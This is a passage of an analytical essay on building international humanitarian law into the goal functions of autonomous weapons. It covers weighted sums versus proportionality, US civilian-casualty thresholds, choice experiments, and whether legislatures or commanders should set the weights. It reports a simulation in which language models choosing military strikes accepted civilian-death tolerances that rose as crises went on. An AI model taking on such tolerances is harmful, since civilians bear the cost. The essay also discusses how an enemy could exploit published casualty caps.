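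Humanitarian law protects those villagers regardless of what the society deploying the system thinks of them, so their protection must not depend on the vote. Aliman and Kester allow for this by letting legal rules constrain the goal function.

### Can a weighted sum express "excessive"?

The rule of proportionality compares civilian harm with military advantage, but it differs in several ways from a weighted sum of the two.

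A weighted sum needs an exchange rate between the mission and civilian harm. With the original weights in the car example, stopping one car offsets exactly one civilian death. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains the rule, gives no such rate. The function's writer has to choose one, and it will also apply in cases nobody anticipated. If destroying one launcher justifies two deaths, a linear function implies that destroying twenty launchers in a depot justifies forty. The writer could give each further death more weight than the last, but would then have to justify that increase as well as the rate.

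A goal function also differs from proportionality in that it only ranks the available options, while proportionality is a test of whether a particular attack is permissible at all. The highest-ranked option can still be unlawful. If the barrier at the gate is broken, firing still scores 2 and doing nothing scores −10, so the system fires, even though the scores don't establish whether the risk to the bystanders is excessive.

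Ranking suits the rule on precautions better, because that rule requires planners to compare ways of attacking. But with the original weights, the system still picks the option expected to kill six times as many civilians. A lawyer would ask whether raising the barrier was a feasible precaution, and the answer depends on how much its 40% failure rate matters.

Under the proportionality rule, only a "concrete and direct" military advantage can justify incidental harm to civilians. But a goal function can include anything measurable, such as fuel, flying time and the cost of the drone, and any item with a positive weight will at some point outweigh a risk to a bystander. To respect proportionality, the function would have to exclude such items when weighing harm to civilians.

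Defenders of numbers reasonably reply that commanders already use an exchange rate, whether or not they write it down. An officer who accepts all the other figures in the example and still raises the barrier has treated a civilian death as a loss of at least 12. Writing the number down exposes it to criticism. Elands and colleagues emphasize that outsiders could inspect an explicit function but not an officer's intuition.

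That is a strong argument for recording the rate, but it does not show that the rate is lawful. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, a chapter published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that using AI in targeting mechanises and "objectivises" rules whose terms are relatively indeterminate. The danger is that a civilian weight of 10 may begin as somebody's guess and, after a few years of missions, officers may come to regard it as what the law requires.

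Some lawyers and computer scientists are less pessimistic. Zurek, Kwik and van Engers propose one way to build the law of targeting into military AI, following the steps commanders already take before they assign force. Any such framework still needs a person to decide how much harm is too much for a given kind of target. A weighted sum can store that judgement and apply it consistently to the attacks its author had in mind, but it gives no warning when an attack is of a kind its author never considered.

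### The American casualty threshold

American forces have used a threshold called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV), the expected number of civilian deaths above which an officer had to ask a higher authority before striking. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) gives two historical values, 30 for the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and 35 for urban strikes in Afghanistan in 2008. Strikes expected to exceed these values could need approval from the Secretary of Defense or even the President.

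Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel, told Defense Daily how the idea arose. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, an armed drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar walking to a car with four other people. Gersten's team believed the four were bodyguards, but a military lawyer in Florida replied that nobody could prove it and forbade the shot. Some months later, US Central Command held a conference to agree in advance on numerical limits on civilian harm. Gersten said that if the limit had been six, the general could have pointed out that only four people were with Omar and fired. So the limit was meant, at least in part, to end arguments with lawyers about proportionality.

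The values varied with the target. Gersten recalled a value of 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. The values roughly trade civilian deaths against the target's importance, but each works as a threshold for approval rather than as a weight. If the value was 30, a strike expected to kill 29 people could go ahead without higher approval, but it might still be unlawful if the target mattered little. A strike that exceeded the value could also go ahead if a senior commander approved it. During the campaign against Islamic State, Gersten would wake the head of Central Command to ask for a value of 15, and by Gersten's account the general agreed "100 times out of 100". If an automatic system had needed the same approval, these calls would only have added a delay and a record of who had agreed.

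David Deptula, a retired general who helped plan the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, objected to the value of zero that applied to most targets for much of the Obama administration. He said it was far stricter than the law and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Chris Woods, director of the monitoring group Airwars, saw strong evidence that civilians fared better when the value was low. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch thought the number was useful mainly because it forced commanders to discuss what was acceptable before they entered a new theatre.

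The more damaging criticism concerned the estimates of civilian deaths that officers compared with the value. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon chief of high-value targeting, said that planners in 2003 had used old census figures for Iraq and that the military never checked predicted deaths against actual ones. In March 2017, an American bomb aimed at two snipers in Mosul set off explosives that Islamic State had placed in the building, killing more than 100 civilians. The officer who approved the strike did not know the civilians were there. No threshold would have stopped that strike, and neither would a civilian weight of 1,000, because a goal function multiplies the weight by the estimated number of civilians present.

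In 2021 the Pentagon told Defense Daily that it had stopped using the values in 2018 because they were neither effective nor useful. It was then preparing a new instruction on civilian harm but had not said whether the values would return. In August 2022 it released a broader plan, which Garlasco described to The Intercept (2022) as the American military's first department-wide standard for civilian harm. *The Pentagon is About to Make a Big Mistake* (Finkelstein, 2025) reported that officials had marked the plan and its centre for elimination, although a later report from the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon is now called, still describes the centre's work in fiscal 2025. The 2021 statement appears to be the last public statement about the values. Rules of engagement are often classified, so a command could be using a similar number today without the public knowing.

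A planning system still has some tolerance for civilian deaths when no official number is set. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises in which language models chose military actions without being given a casualty value, and assigned an expected number of civilian deaths to each strike on a civilian or dual-use target, such as a power station. These strikes averaged 28.4 expected deaths when LLaMA-3.1 chose them and 17.6 when Gemini-2.5 did. Across the models, the average rose from 16.5 early in a crisis to 27.7 late in it. AI companies have since replaced these models with much stronger ones that may behave differently. The result is still a good reason to specify how much weight the system should give civilian harm, because a force that doesn't will get whatever tolerance the model happens to have.

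### Finding the weights by experiment

Where could a defensible weight come from? TNO's researchers looked to choice experiments, a method that economists use to find out what people value without asking them directly. Participants see pairs of options and pick one from each pair. A statistician then looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable, usually by assuming that

*Probability of choosing A = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))*

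where e is the constant 2.718... If two options have equal scores, people should split evenly between them, and the wider the gap, the more of them should choose the better one. Suppose a group of officers faced the car at the gate, with every weight fixed except the one for civilians, and half of them chose to fire. The fitted civilian weight would be 12, the value at which the two options tie.

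Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) carried out such an experiment for self-driving cars, described in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*. They recruited 89 people at a Dutch university, most of them students, and showed each of them 24 dilemmas. The options differed in physical and psychological harm, how far the victim was to blame, the victim's age, whether the car broke the law, and environmental damage. In pilot tests, physical harm outweighed every other factor, so the model first checks whether one option involves at most a minor injury and the other a serious injury or a death. If so, the car takes the milder option. The model weighs the factors against each other only when both options fall in the same severity group.

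The model predicted 63.8 percent of choices correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Agreement among participants was 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The average weights therefore describe a compromise that many participants might reject.

These weights should worry anyone who wants to put them in a weapon. In the life-threatening dilemmas, the fuller version of the model deducts 1.87 points for a severe breach of traffic law, but a death scores only 1.15 points worse than a serious injury. The opening rule does not help, because it puts deaths and serious injuries in the same group. If everything else were equal, a car that followed these weights would let someone die to avoid a severe traffic offence, even if committing the offence would limit the harm to a serious injury. The participants are very unlikely to have wanted this,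 because when Gros and colleagues asked which factors should always count, every participant named physical harm and only 13 percent named legality. Many of the estimated weights were strongly correlated, which makes individual values unreliable, and the researchers later simplified the model for that reason. A commander who received only the finished list of weights could not tell that they were unreliable.

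People also resist some trade-offs that a weighted sum treats as acceptable. Psychologists call a trade-off taboo when it sets things from different spheres of life against each other, such as friendship against money. *Taboo trade-off aversion* (Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues, 2018), which Elands and colleagues cite in their plans, extends the usual model by subtracting a penalty from any option that involves a taboo trade-off. Its estimates suggest that respondents avoided such trade-offs more than the ordinary weights would predict. *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors* (Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to health decisions, in which lives are weighed against money.

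For a weapon, a taboo trade might be using a cheap unguided bomb where an expensive guided one would spare nearby civilians. An ordinary weighted sum allows this if it saves enough money. Adding a penalty for taboo trades makes the choice much harder to justify, and an infinite penalty is a hard constraint. But nobody can treat every trade involving civilian lives as taboo and still apply the law of war, because proportionality requires commanders to compare those lives with a military gain. An experimenter would have to separate the trades people reject on reflection from those they only find painful to think about.

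In 2019 Elands and colleagues announced that military choice experiments would begin within a year. The work on cars, which Kester co-wrote, clearly continues that programme, but TNO does not seem to have published a military version. Heijnen and colleagues' later chapter on military AI, which Elands and Kester also co-wrote, treats the ethical goal function as one method among many, illustrates it with a car, and reports no weights.

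*Autonomous military systems beyond human control*, the closest military study on this question, consulted 1,980 Australians about a minesweeping submarine and a drone that can drop bombs. Participants had a limited budget to spend on design features, so they had to decide which values mattered most. The study is evidence that a state can consult the public about such weapons, but its results do not establish how much weight a goal function should give to destroying a launcher relative to sparing a farmer.

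Even a perfect choice experiment would measure only what people prefer, and those preferences might be unlawful, for example if people valued enemy civilians half as much as their own. Choice experiments are more useful for checking a proposed weight against the judgement of experienced officers and lawyers than for producing one.

### Weights inside hard limits

Most of these difficulties are reasons for a combined design, in which the system discards every course of action that breaks a hard constraint and then chooses the best-scoring of the rest. Elands and colleagues call this an "interesting option". They would hard-code some rules, such as the rules of engagement, as a "red line", and accept that the system may then miss the highest-scoring solution. In return, people would understand its behaviour more quickly and trust it more. The car model of Gros and colleagues similarly puts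 its rule about physical harm ahead of the weights.

Combining constraints with a weighted sum fits the law better than a weighted sum alone. Absolute prohibitions, such as the ban on attacking civilians, become constraints. A cap on expected deaths, set well below what the law might allow, can stand in for proportionality. The weights are then used to compare the options that remain within these limits.

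The weights matter less when the cap on expected civilian deaths is stricter. At the gate, a cap of 0.5 permits only the barrier, so the choice doesn't depend on whether a civilian death is weighted at 10 or 13. A cap of 1 permits both options, and the choice between them then depends on that weight. A force that distrusts its weights should therefore tighten its caps.

A goal function should give civilian harm a weight above zero even if it also caps expected civilian deaths. A system with a cap of 0.5 expected deaths and no civilian weight would accept 0.49 expected deaths to save a minute of flying time, because harm below the cap would not lower a plan's score.

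A cap also means that a small error in an estimate can change the decision. Firing exceeds the cap of 0.5 because a 0.2 chance of killing the three bystanders gives 0.6 expected deaths. If the software put that chance at 0.16, expected deaths would be 0.48 and firing would be permissible again. A camera at a gate is unlikely to distinguish reliably between those two probabilities. A drafter could require the system to use the upper end of its range of estimates, but this would also block more lawful shots.

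The wording of the cap matters just as much. An attack with a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing 60 people has the same expected number of deaths as firing at the gate, but few commanders would consider them equivalent, and some would want a separate limit on the largest possible number of deaths. A cap on each attack also doesn't limit the total. If a drone makes ten attacks with 0.4 expected deaths each, every attack stays within the cap, but the expected total is four deaths.

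Sometimes no useful option will satisfy the constraints. If the barrier is broken and the cap is 0.5, the system is not allowed to fire, and there is no time to ask an officer for an exception when the threat is a car bomb. If the car does contain a bomb, two soldiers die. The person who set the cap accepted that result in advance to protect the bystanders, and would have accepted a risk to the bystanders by setting it higher.

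## Should the legislature set the legal and ethical terms?

In 2019 Elands and colleagues proposed that the legislature, which they considered "rightfully entitled" to do so, should decide questions such as how to weigh bystanders against soldiers at the gate. They had observed that soldiers who have to interpret rules of engagement in a hurry can feel uncertain or uncomfortable about the ethics.

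Their scheme follows the separation of powers. The table sets it out, with invented examples from the hunt for missile launchers.

| Who | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Writes the ethical goal function, which expresses law and ethics for every kind of mission | Sets the weight of a civilian death |
| Government and military authorities | Set the strategic goals and the rules of engagement for one mission | Order the destruction of the launchers and forbid firing within 500 metres of a school |
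| Commander | Writes the mission goal function within those terms | Decides how much a launcher counts against a radar |
| Manufacturer | Verifies before deployment that the system follows its goal functions | Runs simulated attacks near inhabited barns |
| Courts | Judge who is accountable for unlawful acts | Examine the commander and the manufacturer after nine people die in a barn |

The machine may never change its own goal function. Engineers decide how the system solves a problem but leave its aims to others. Elands and colleagues point out that in older systems, the manufacturer's programmers often built the aims into the code, where they are hard to update. If a mission has to start before an ethical goal function exists, the commander may write that too, and the legislature evaluates it afterwards.

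The scheme has a gap, because the effect of the legislature's weights depends on the weights the commander sets. Suppose parliament sets the deduction for a civilian death at 13, which makes the system at the gate raise the barrier. If the commander then raises the reward for stopping the car from 10 to 20, firing scores 9.2 and raising the barrier 6.7, so the system fires even though parliament's number has not changed. Elands and colleagues require the mission goal function to comply with the ethical one, but they do not explain how to test this. The legislature would have to fix the ratio between the two weights or cap the commander's, and either step would involve it in military judgement much more than the table suggests.

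### The duty to justify an override

The commander can veto the system's plan, and the commander or an operator can abort the mission if the system performs far below expectations or does something its goal functions do not support. But anyone who overrides a plan that the system derived from its goal functions is accountable for disregarding the terms set by higher authorities, and may have to justify the decision to the judicial authorities.

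Without such a rule, parliament's terms would bind only the commanders who agreed with them. An officer who thought the weight given to civilian harm was too high could order a shot that the system had rejected.

The rule also covers an officer who wants to use less force, and it works badly in that case. Suppose the system proposes to strike a launcher, and the commander has a hunch that no sensor data supports: people are sleeping in the barn beside it. The commander can approve the strike without explanation but may have to explain the hunch to a judge if they veto it, so an officer who worries about their career has a reason to let the strike go ahead. Additional Protocol I, by contrast, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the civilian harm would be excessive.

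Arkin's governor handles this better, because its heavy procedure applies only to overriding a refusal to fire. The TNO scheme could adopt the same difference and ask an officer who holds fire for no more than a short record of the reason. (It should ask for something, because holding fire can also cost lives, as it would for the convoy in the ambush.)

### The argument for the legislature

Elands and colleagues give their reasons for choosing the legislature in several places. Put together, they form an argument with four premises:

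1. How much harm a mission may do to civilians, and for what gain, is a question about a society's values.
2. An elected legislature has the authority to answer such questions for the state.
3. It can answer them in advance, without the time pressure that commanders face.
4. Once it publishes its answers, outsiders can inspect them and object.

If these premises are all true, the legislature seems to be the right body to write the ethical goal function. Each premise has some merit, but each also faces a serious objection.

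### Society's values and the problem of combining them

The claim about values draws on Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, which Elands and colleagues cite. Rahwan starts from the familiar "human in the loop", a person who supervises an automated system, corrects its mistakes and can answer for them. This is enough when everyone shares the same goal, such as landing a plane safely. When a system affects many people with different interests, however, society also has to agree on which trade-offs the system may make and who bears the costs. One of Rahwan's examples is how much collateral damage, if any, is acceptable in autonomous warfare. Rahwan sums up the idea as a formula:

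*Society in the loop = human in the loop + social contract.*

This seems right about expertise. A drone operator may be very good at noticing that the camera has misidentified a civilian as a combatant, but that skill gives the operator no special standing to decide how many civilian deaths are acceptable to destroy a launcher.

The contract is less convincing in war than on the road. Pedestrians and passengers vote in the same elections, so both can defend their interests, but the villagers beside the launcher have no vote and get nothing in return for the risk.

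Even people who have a vote disagree with one another, and the 2019 article offers no method for combining their views into one set of weights. Aliman and Kester's method is to add up everyone's scores, but a parliament might find one consequence of this hard to accept.

Imagine a hundred citizens who care about only two things, sparing foreign civilians and sparing their own soldiers. Sixty of them give civilians a weight of 0.4 and soldiers 0.6. The other forty feel strongly and give civilians 0.9 and soldiers 0.1. The average weight for civilians is

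*(60 × 0.4 + 40 × 0.9) ÷ 100 = 0.6*

so the society's function puts a foreign civilian ahead of a soldier. If the hundred citizens voted on the same question, soldiers would win by sixty to forty. The sum takes account of how strongly people feel, while the vote counts heads, and nothing in the idea of a social contract determines which is fairer. The sum also rewards exaggeration. If the sixty declared a civilian weight of zero, the average would fall to 0.36 and they would get their way.

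Majority voting can leave a legislature without a consistent order of priorities even when every party has one, a problem the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. For example, three parties might hold equal numbers of seats. The first ranks sparing civilians first, sparing soldiers second and finishing quickly third. The second ranks soldiers first, speed second and civilians third. The third ranks speed first, civilians second and soldiers third. Two of the three parties then put civilians above soldiers, two put soldiers above speed, and two put speed above civilians. Each priority loses to another by majority vote, so whoever schedules the votes can decide the result.

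A defender of the scheme can reply that parliaments face the same problem with every budget and still pass them. Rahwan's example is speed limits. A limit of zero would prevent every accident, but regulators choose a higher one that society is comfortable with and adjust it as they learn. This is a good reply when the legislature is setting a single number. If members are voting only on how far from a school a drone must hold fire, and each member likes a distance less the further it is from their own ideal, the distance the middle member prefers will beat every alternative. The reply is weaker for a function with dozens of weights that affect one another. Rahwan concedes that people may find the trade-offs in an algorithm much harder even to identify than those in a speed limit.

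Aliman and Kester would also allow a group of representative experts, for example from the legislature, to write a function that approximates the sum of citizens' values. This is more practical, but it loses much of the reason for asking citizens, because the result then depends on how well the experts represent them.

Rahwan also describes a proposal by Leben for driverless cars, based on the philosopher John Rawls. The car should act as people would want if they did not know whether they would be its passenger or a pedestrian. For the launcher, people would choose the rules without knowing whether they would be a soldier, a resident of the city under attack or the farmer next door. A major advantage of this approach is that it includes the farmer. However, Leben expects people in that position to choose whatever makes the worst outcome least bad, and in the gate example that rule left out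 how probable the worst outcome was.

### Authority and skill

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to "make Rules for the Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Limit Military Operations*, this and related powers arguably give Congress ample authority to legislate on how the forces may be used.

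In practice the executive writes the rules. The Pentagon's joint staff drafts the standing rules of engagement for all operations abroad, the Secretary of Defense approves them, and most of the text is secret. Mansour (2026) argues in *Congressional Authority to Regulate Military Operations* that Congress could enact standing rules by statute. But presidents have interpreted their power as commander in chief very broadly, and courts have been reluctant to interfere. Justice Department lawyers asserted in a 2002 memorandum that Congress could not regulate how a president controls operations during a war. The government later withdrew the memorandum, but Mansour thinks a future president could revive its reasoning and cite the demands of AI-driven warfare.

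Congress's authority to legislate a goal function may depend on the level of war and the kind of decision the function covers. Mansour thinks congressional authority is most plausible at the strategic and operational levels, where Congress shares power with the president, and notes that people often treat tactical decisions as the president's alone. Daniel Maurer, a law professor whose work Mansour discusses, would let Congress legislate on rules that implement legal obligations but not on discretionary military judgement.

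A ban on attacking hospitals falls clearly on Congress's side of both lines. A civilian weight is harder to place because it implements the rule of proportionality but also helps decide, in every attack, which target the system strikes and how. In 1916, former president William Howard Taft wrote that Congress could not order the army to fight battles on a certain plan. A president's lawyers would probably say that a statute fixing the weight of civilians relative to launchers comes close to doing that.

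The American arrangement is not universal. In some countries, parliaments that follow missions closely have influenced rules of engagement, and a constitution could give them a larger role. This weakens the objection about practice, but most legislatures would still be doing something new, which is a reason for caution about how well they would do it.

Legislators' skill is a more serious worry. Carleton University describes a study by David Auerswald, Philippe Lagassé and Stephen Saideman that compared legislatures in 15 countries. In some, oversight does a lot to guide the defence establishment, while in others legislators are largely ignorant and uninvolved. The researchers attribute the difference to the number and scope of the committees responsible for the military, and to party politics within them.

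Besides knowing about defence, legislators would need to express what they want in terms that engineers can use. Rahwan observes that legislators and ethicists are good at spotting moral hazards but cannot always do this. A parliament might well enact that "the system shall give great weight to civilian life". If an engineer then had to decide whether "great" means a weight of 10 or 13, the engineer would be making the choice under parliament's authority.

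Legislators can regulate medicines and nuclear power without being chemists or physicists because they have help from expert staff and agencies. They could get similar help here. Members do not need to understand the algebra if somebody shows them how the system would carry out the same thirty attacks with a weight of 10 and with a weight of 13. Rahwan warns, though, that engineers also struggle to describe their systems in terms that ethicists and lawyers can easily understand, so engineers would need help too. The variation among the 15 countries is mildly encouraging, since it suggests that legislators' ignorance depends partly on how a parliament organises its committees.

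### A majority for an unlawful weight

Suppose a parliament votes publicly, by a large majority, to have an autonomous military system give harm to foreign civilians half the weight of harm to its own citizens. Although the right body has made the choice by the right procedure, its vote does not make that weighting lawful.

A state cannot use its own legislation to excuse breaking a treaty, and the officer who uses the function remains responsible for the attack. The TNO scheme might put that officer in a difficult position by requiring them to justify departing from a function they could not lawfully follow.

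Elands and colleagues include the laws of war in their ethical goal function and rely on the courts to ensure that every branch respects it. But the courts judge whether the function has been honoured, and any unlawful weight set by the legislature would be part of that function. The courts also act mainly after a mission has gone wrong. The legislature's weights therefore need a legal check before the weapon uses them.

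### Deciding in advance

A parliament can take a year to debate how much risk to civilians is acceptable, while a commander may have an hour to decide. This is an advantage, but parliaments do not always use the time they have. Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress authorised force against those responsible. A legislature that wrote its first ethical goal function so soon after an attack could easily give foreign civilians less protection than it would have chosen a year earlier.

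The remedy is to write the general terms in peacetime, and armed forces already do something similar. Mansour explains that the American standing rules of engagement apply immediately if an unexpected conflict breaks out and remain in force until commanders issue rules for the particular mission. General terms written long in advance can therefore work as a starting point, although the executive wrote the American rules.

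General terms can still produce bad results in situations that their drafters did not foresee. *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI* (Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven, 2023) gives an example. Refugees are walking towards a United Nations compound as dozens of small drones armed with grenades fly towards it. The commander shoots down only drones that are not above the refugees, because exploding grenades could kill the people below. Then the commander loses the video feed. The counter-drone system's automatic mode can still avoid firing at drones above people, but it is less accurate than a skilled operator. Ceasing fire would protect the refugees from falling grenades while they are on the road, but would leave them exposed to the attack once they reach the compound and cannot find immediate shelter.

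Suppose a legislature flatly banned shooting at any drone above civilians. The ban would protect the refugees for the first few minutes, but it might get them killed soon afterwards if the drones began to attack them directly. This is a point in favour of goal functions, because a weight on harm to refugees would cover deaths from both falling grenades and a direct drone attack, so the system could change its behaviour as the danger changed.

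The same example shows the limits of a goal function. Later in the story, rocket artillery gathers in the village, and the commander must decide whether to send the observation drone to look at it. If nobody had included that threat in the goal function, the function could not guide the choice. The 2023 paper requires the human operator to take over in such a case. That is sensible, but it means the legislature's calm deliberation does not help in the situations where an officer most needs guidance.

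Updating the function would help with the next mission. In 2019, Elands and colleagues called for continuous updates because both society and technology change. But few parliaments would revise the weights even once a year, and an enemy can change tactics in a week.

### Publishing the terms

Elands and colleagues want nations to publish their ethical goal functions so that NGOs, NATO, partner countries and courts can examine them. They also suggest that blockchain might prevent tampering with the function supplied to the system. Aliman and Kester also recommend publication, partly because it could help countries coordinate their use of AI.

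An enemy can also read the function. If it never permits an attack with more than 15 expected civilian deaths, a militia knows that 16 hostages around a launcher will protect it. Aliman and Kester analyse the general problem, which is that someone who understands human ethical intuitions can look for situations that a goal function scores wrongly, without needing to fool the sensors. Publishing the cap could therefore make civilians less safe by giving the militia a reason to gather them.

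Enemies can exploit limits on force even when the detailed rules are secret. The law of war is public, and the Taliban used human shields against forces whose detailed rules of engagement were mostly secret. An enemy would learn almost nothing new from a published ban on attacking hospitals, but it would learn from a published numerical limit on civilian deaths how many hostages it needs.

The public would also learn less from the numbers than it might expect. Rahwan argues that reading a modern learning system's source code reveals little about its behaviour, and that transparency should concern what the system does. A citizen who reads that a civilian death carries a penalty of 10 points cannot tell whether the gun at the gate will fire. The results of a thousand simulated approaches to the gate would show this, but they would be even more useful to a bomber. The best compromise is probably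 to publish the prohibitions and let a few legislators with security clearance see the numbers and the test results. This gives up some of the public scrutiny that Elands and colleagues hoped for, since an NGO could not object to a weight it had not seen.

### From one function to four loops

TNO's researchers have moved away from a single legislated goal function. In *Moral programming*, Aliman and Kester (2022) outlined a scheme for large-scale uses of AI in which the legislature supplies only the law, and the organisation that carries out the operation writes the goal function within the limits of that law. They emphasise that any moral model could be wrong and must therefore be easy to update. They also worry that central regulation might create layers of bureaucracy that cannot keep up with the technology.

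In the 2023 paper, Elands and colleagues put the legislator on a team with lawyers, ethicists, soldiers, engineers, AI developers and NGOs. The government would probably choose the members, and every member has a mandate to decide. For one system in one setting, the team assesses what unintended harm the system could do, defines the goals and values that apply, and decides how to put them into the machine. A set of rules may be enough for a fairly predictable system such as Goalkeeper, a Dutch naval gun that defends ships at close range. A complex and urgent situation may require a mathematical model of harm. If the tests go well, the team can declare the system fit for its first use on that mission.

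The paper still holds the legislator responsible for specifying values, though it says this is "as yet unusual" in military operations. It gives no rule for settling disagreements within the team, so the problem of combining values recurs on a smaller scale. It also notes that no institution yet checks whether a team adequately represents everyone concerned.

By 2024 Heijnen and colleagues had developed this into a socio-technical feedback loop made up of four nested loops. The outermost and slowest is governance, where legislators and others make laws and principles. Governance shapes the design loop, which determines what the people and the machine each do and what the system must be able to do. In the development loop, engineers build and test the system, and the organisation trains the people who will work with it. In the operation loop, a unit sets the system up for a mission and uses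 it. Experience from operation can then lead to changes in the outer loops. If the remotely activated guns at an urban base keep endangering bystanders, the operators may get new training, designers may change the guns, and the authorities may eventually change the rules.

The ethical goal function is now one of fifteen methods and functions in the chapter's list, and "various stakeholders" write it. The list names legislators for only one method, restricting where a system may be used, such as by banning its use in urban environments. The chapter assigns no general responsibilities to any group, because these depend on the methods chosen for each system.

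In 2019 the aim was a function that would preferably apply to any type of military operation. Heijnen and colleagues concede that no single method suits every use of AI, and that none can guarantee responsible behaviour in every situation. Most importantly, they recognise that people make moral choices at every stage, and they warn against a developer deciding alone how a moral value should affect the system's behaviour. Having the legislature choose the values and engineers implement them could not have prevented this, because someone still has to turn a phrase like "great weight" into a number.

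The later approach is more realistic, but it makes accountability harder. Under the 2019 scheme, anyone who wanted to know why a civilian death subtracted 10 points could ask the legislature. In a four-loop system, the number may come from a workshop, a requirement, a test and a last-minute setting, each with different participants. Heijnen and colleagues believe that their method makes responsibility more explicit, but it will do so only if somebody records who made each choice. Otherwise, it recreates the many hands problem criticized in the 2019 article.

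No state appears to have adopted the original scheme, not even the Netherlands, where TNO does research for the defence ministry. The 2023 paper described even the feedback loop as "still heavily under research", and in 2024 the researchers were still testing it on realistic cases.

### Legislating without numbers

The legislature could avoid many of these objections by taking a more modest role. It would pass a statute setting out principles, limits and procedure, and leave others to set the numbers.

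The principles would settle questions of value that do not need a figure, for example by requiring that civilian deaths carry the same weight regardless of nationality. The limits would prohibit certain actions by autonomous weapons outright or ban their use in certain places, such as the urban ban in Heijnen and colleagues' list. The procedure would determine who chooses the weights and caps, who must approve and record them, and when the choice expires.

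The legislature's limits would have to enter the specification as hard constraints. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) explains that a boundary that gives way under enough reward is only a preference with a high weight. If the legislature bans attacks on hospitals and an engineer implements the ban as a 1,000-point penalty, a commander who values destroying a hospital at 1,001 points can have it bombed.

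Legislators are well equipped to set limits of this kind. A member can judge whether armed drones should hunt for targets in cities without a crew, even if they don't know whether a civilian weight should be 10 or 13. Parliament can vote on each limit separately, which makes it easier to see what a majority supports, and it can publish the statute without revealing how many hostages a militia would need to deter an attack. In the United States, such limits would also be easier to defend against a president's claim to control tactics.

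A legislature has good reasons to leave even simple numbers, such as a minimum distance from schools, out of a statute. The right distance depends on the weapon and the terrain, and a figure in a statute is difficult to change during a campaign. The legislature could instead require the government to set a distance before each mission and record its reasons.

Limits without numbers can still put lives at risk. If the statute bans autonomous weapons from cities and the enemy drives a launcher into one, the force must send a crew or let the launcher fire. Legislators may reasonably decide that the ban is worth that risk, but they should debate the case before they vote.

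The larger weakness is that broad principles can leave almost every choice undecided. A law that requires "due regard for civilian life" would permit a weight of either 2 or 200. Much of the control therefore has to come from the procedure, which must name the office that chooses the number and make its holder sign for it. At the gate, someone still has to choose between 10 and 13, and under such a statute that would probably be a minister or a commander.

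## Should the commander set them, even when time is short?

The law of war already gives commanders part of the task. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions. They must limit civilian harm, refrain from excessive attacks, and do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one whose attack endangers civilians least. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, argues that the duty to verify targets is older than the protocol, which would mean it also binds states that never joined, such as the United States.

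Commanders also know more about the mission than a legislature setting limits in peacetime can. The officer planning an attack may know, for example, that a local school closed last week and that forty people now shelter in it, and can then write that into the specification.

Lawyers disagree about how far down the ranks the duty reaches. A speaker at a Sanremo roundtable held by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021) linked the duty to people with the authority and practical ability to take precautions, and said it usually continues until the attack. Switzerland once accepted the detailed duties only for commanders of battalions and larger units. The ICRC uses "commander" for everyone from strategic leaders to a non-commissioned soldier in charge of a few others. The lower ranks matter with autonomous weapons because a sergeant who picks a search area and launches a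 drone may be the last person to decide anything about the attack.

However, the legal duty supports only part of the commander's claim. A commander who must refrain from excessive attacks needs the power to forbid the system to make them, and no minister can lawfully take that power away. But Article 57 does not entitle the commander to accept more civilian harm than the state has allowed. If the government caps expected civilian deaths at 0.5 per attack, a commander does not breach any duty of precaution by staying under the cap, even if the law would have permitted 2.

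The law makes some allowance for haste. Quéguiner accepts that commanders need a faster analysis based on "predetermined criteria" when a target appears suddenly, provided that the analysis leaves room for practical precautions. Somebody therefore has to prepare the criteria beforehand. Quéguiner cites a Human Rights Watch investigation of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which found that American checks on collateral damage usually worked rather well for planned strikes. For sudden targets, officers had no time for precise estimates, and the bombing was often disproportionate.

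### The clause for urgent missions

When time is short, the TNO scheme of 2019 lets the commander write the ethical goal function if none exists yet, which is a much greater power than adding restrictions. Elands and colleagues devote one sentence to this. They set no deadline for the legislature's later evaluation, no end date for the commander's weights, and no consequence if the legislature rejects those weights.

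The clause is hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument. They want the legislature to decide partly because people are "not necessarily good at" interpreting rules under time pressure, and they expect goal functions to avoid errors caused by haste and the fog of war. Yet when time is shortest, they let the commander set the weights, which requires the hurried judgement they distrust. A hasty mistake in the weights could also do more damage than one about a single strike, because it affects every attack until somebody corrects it.

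One argument for the clause is that an hour at a desk before launch is much better than ten seconds at the gate, and gives the commander time to consult a lawyer. The claim about time pressure is also weaker than it looks, because neither source that Elands and colleagues cite for it tested officers making such choices in a hurry. The sources are Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, a popular book on the psychology of judgement, and Ekelhof's study of targeting.

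### What haste does to moral choices

According to a common theory, people in a hurry rely on intuition. *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making* explains that in moral dilemmas this should push them towards rules such as "do not harm others" and away from weighing harms and benefits. A hurried officer might then forbid attacks that the same officer would permit with more time. Elands and colleagues worry about this because they expect moral pressure to make commanders over-cautious.

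Experiments have produced mixed results on whether time pressure changes people's moral choices. In *Pulling the lever in a hurry*, 25 people had 8 seconds to read and answer each dilemma, while 28 others had no time limit. Time pressure had no detectable effect on which option they chose, but groups this small would reveal only a large effect, so a moderate one remains possible.

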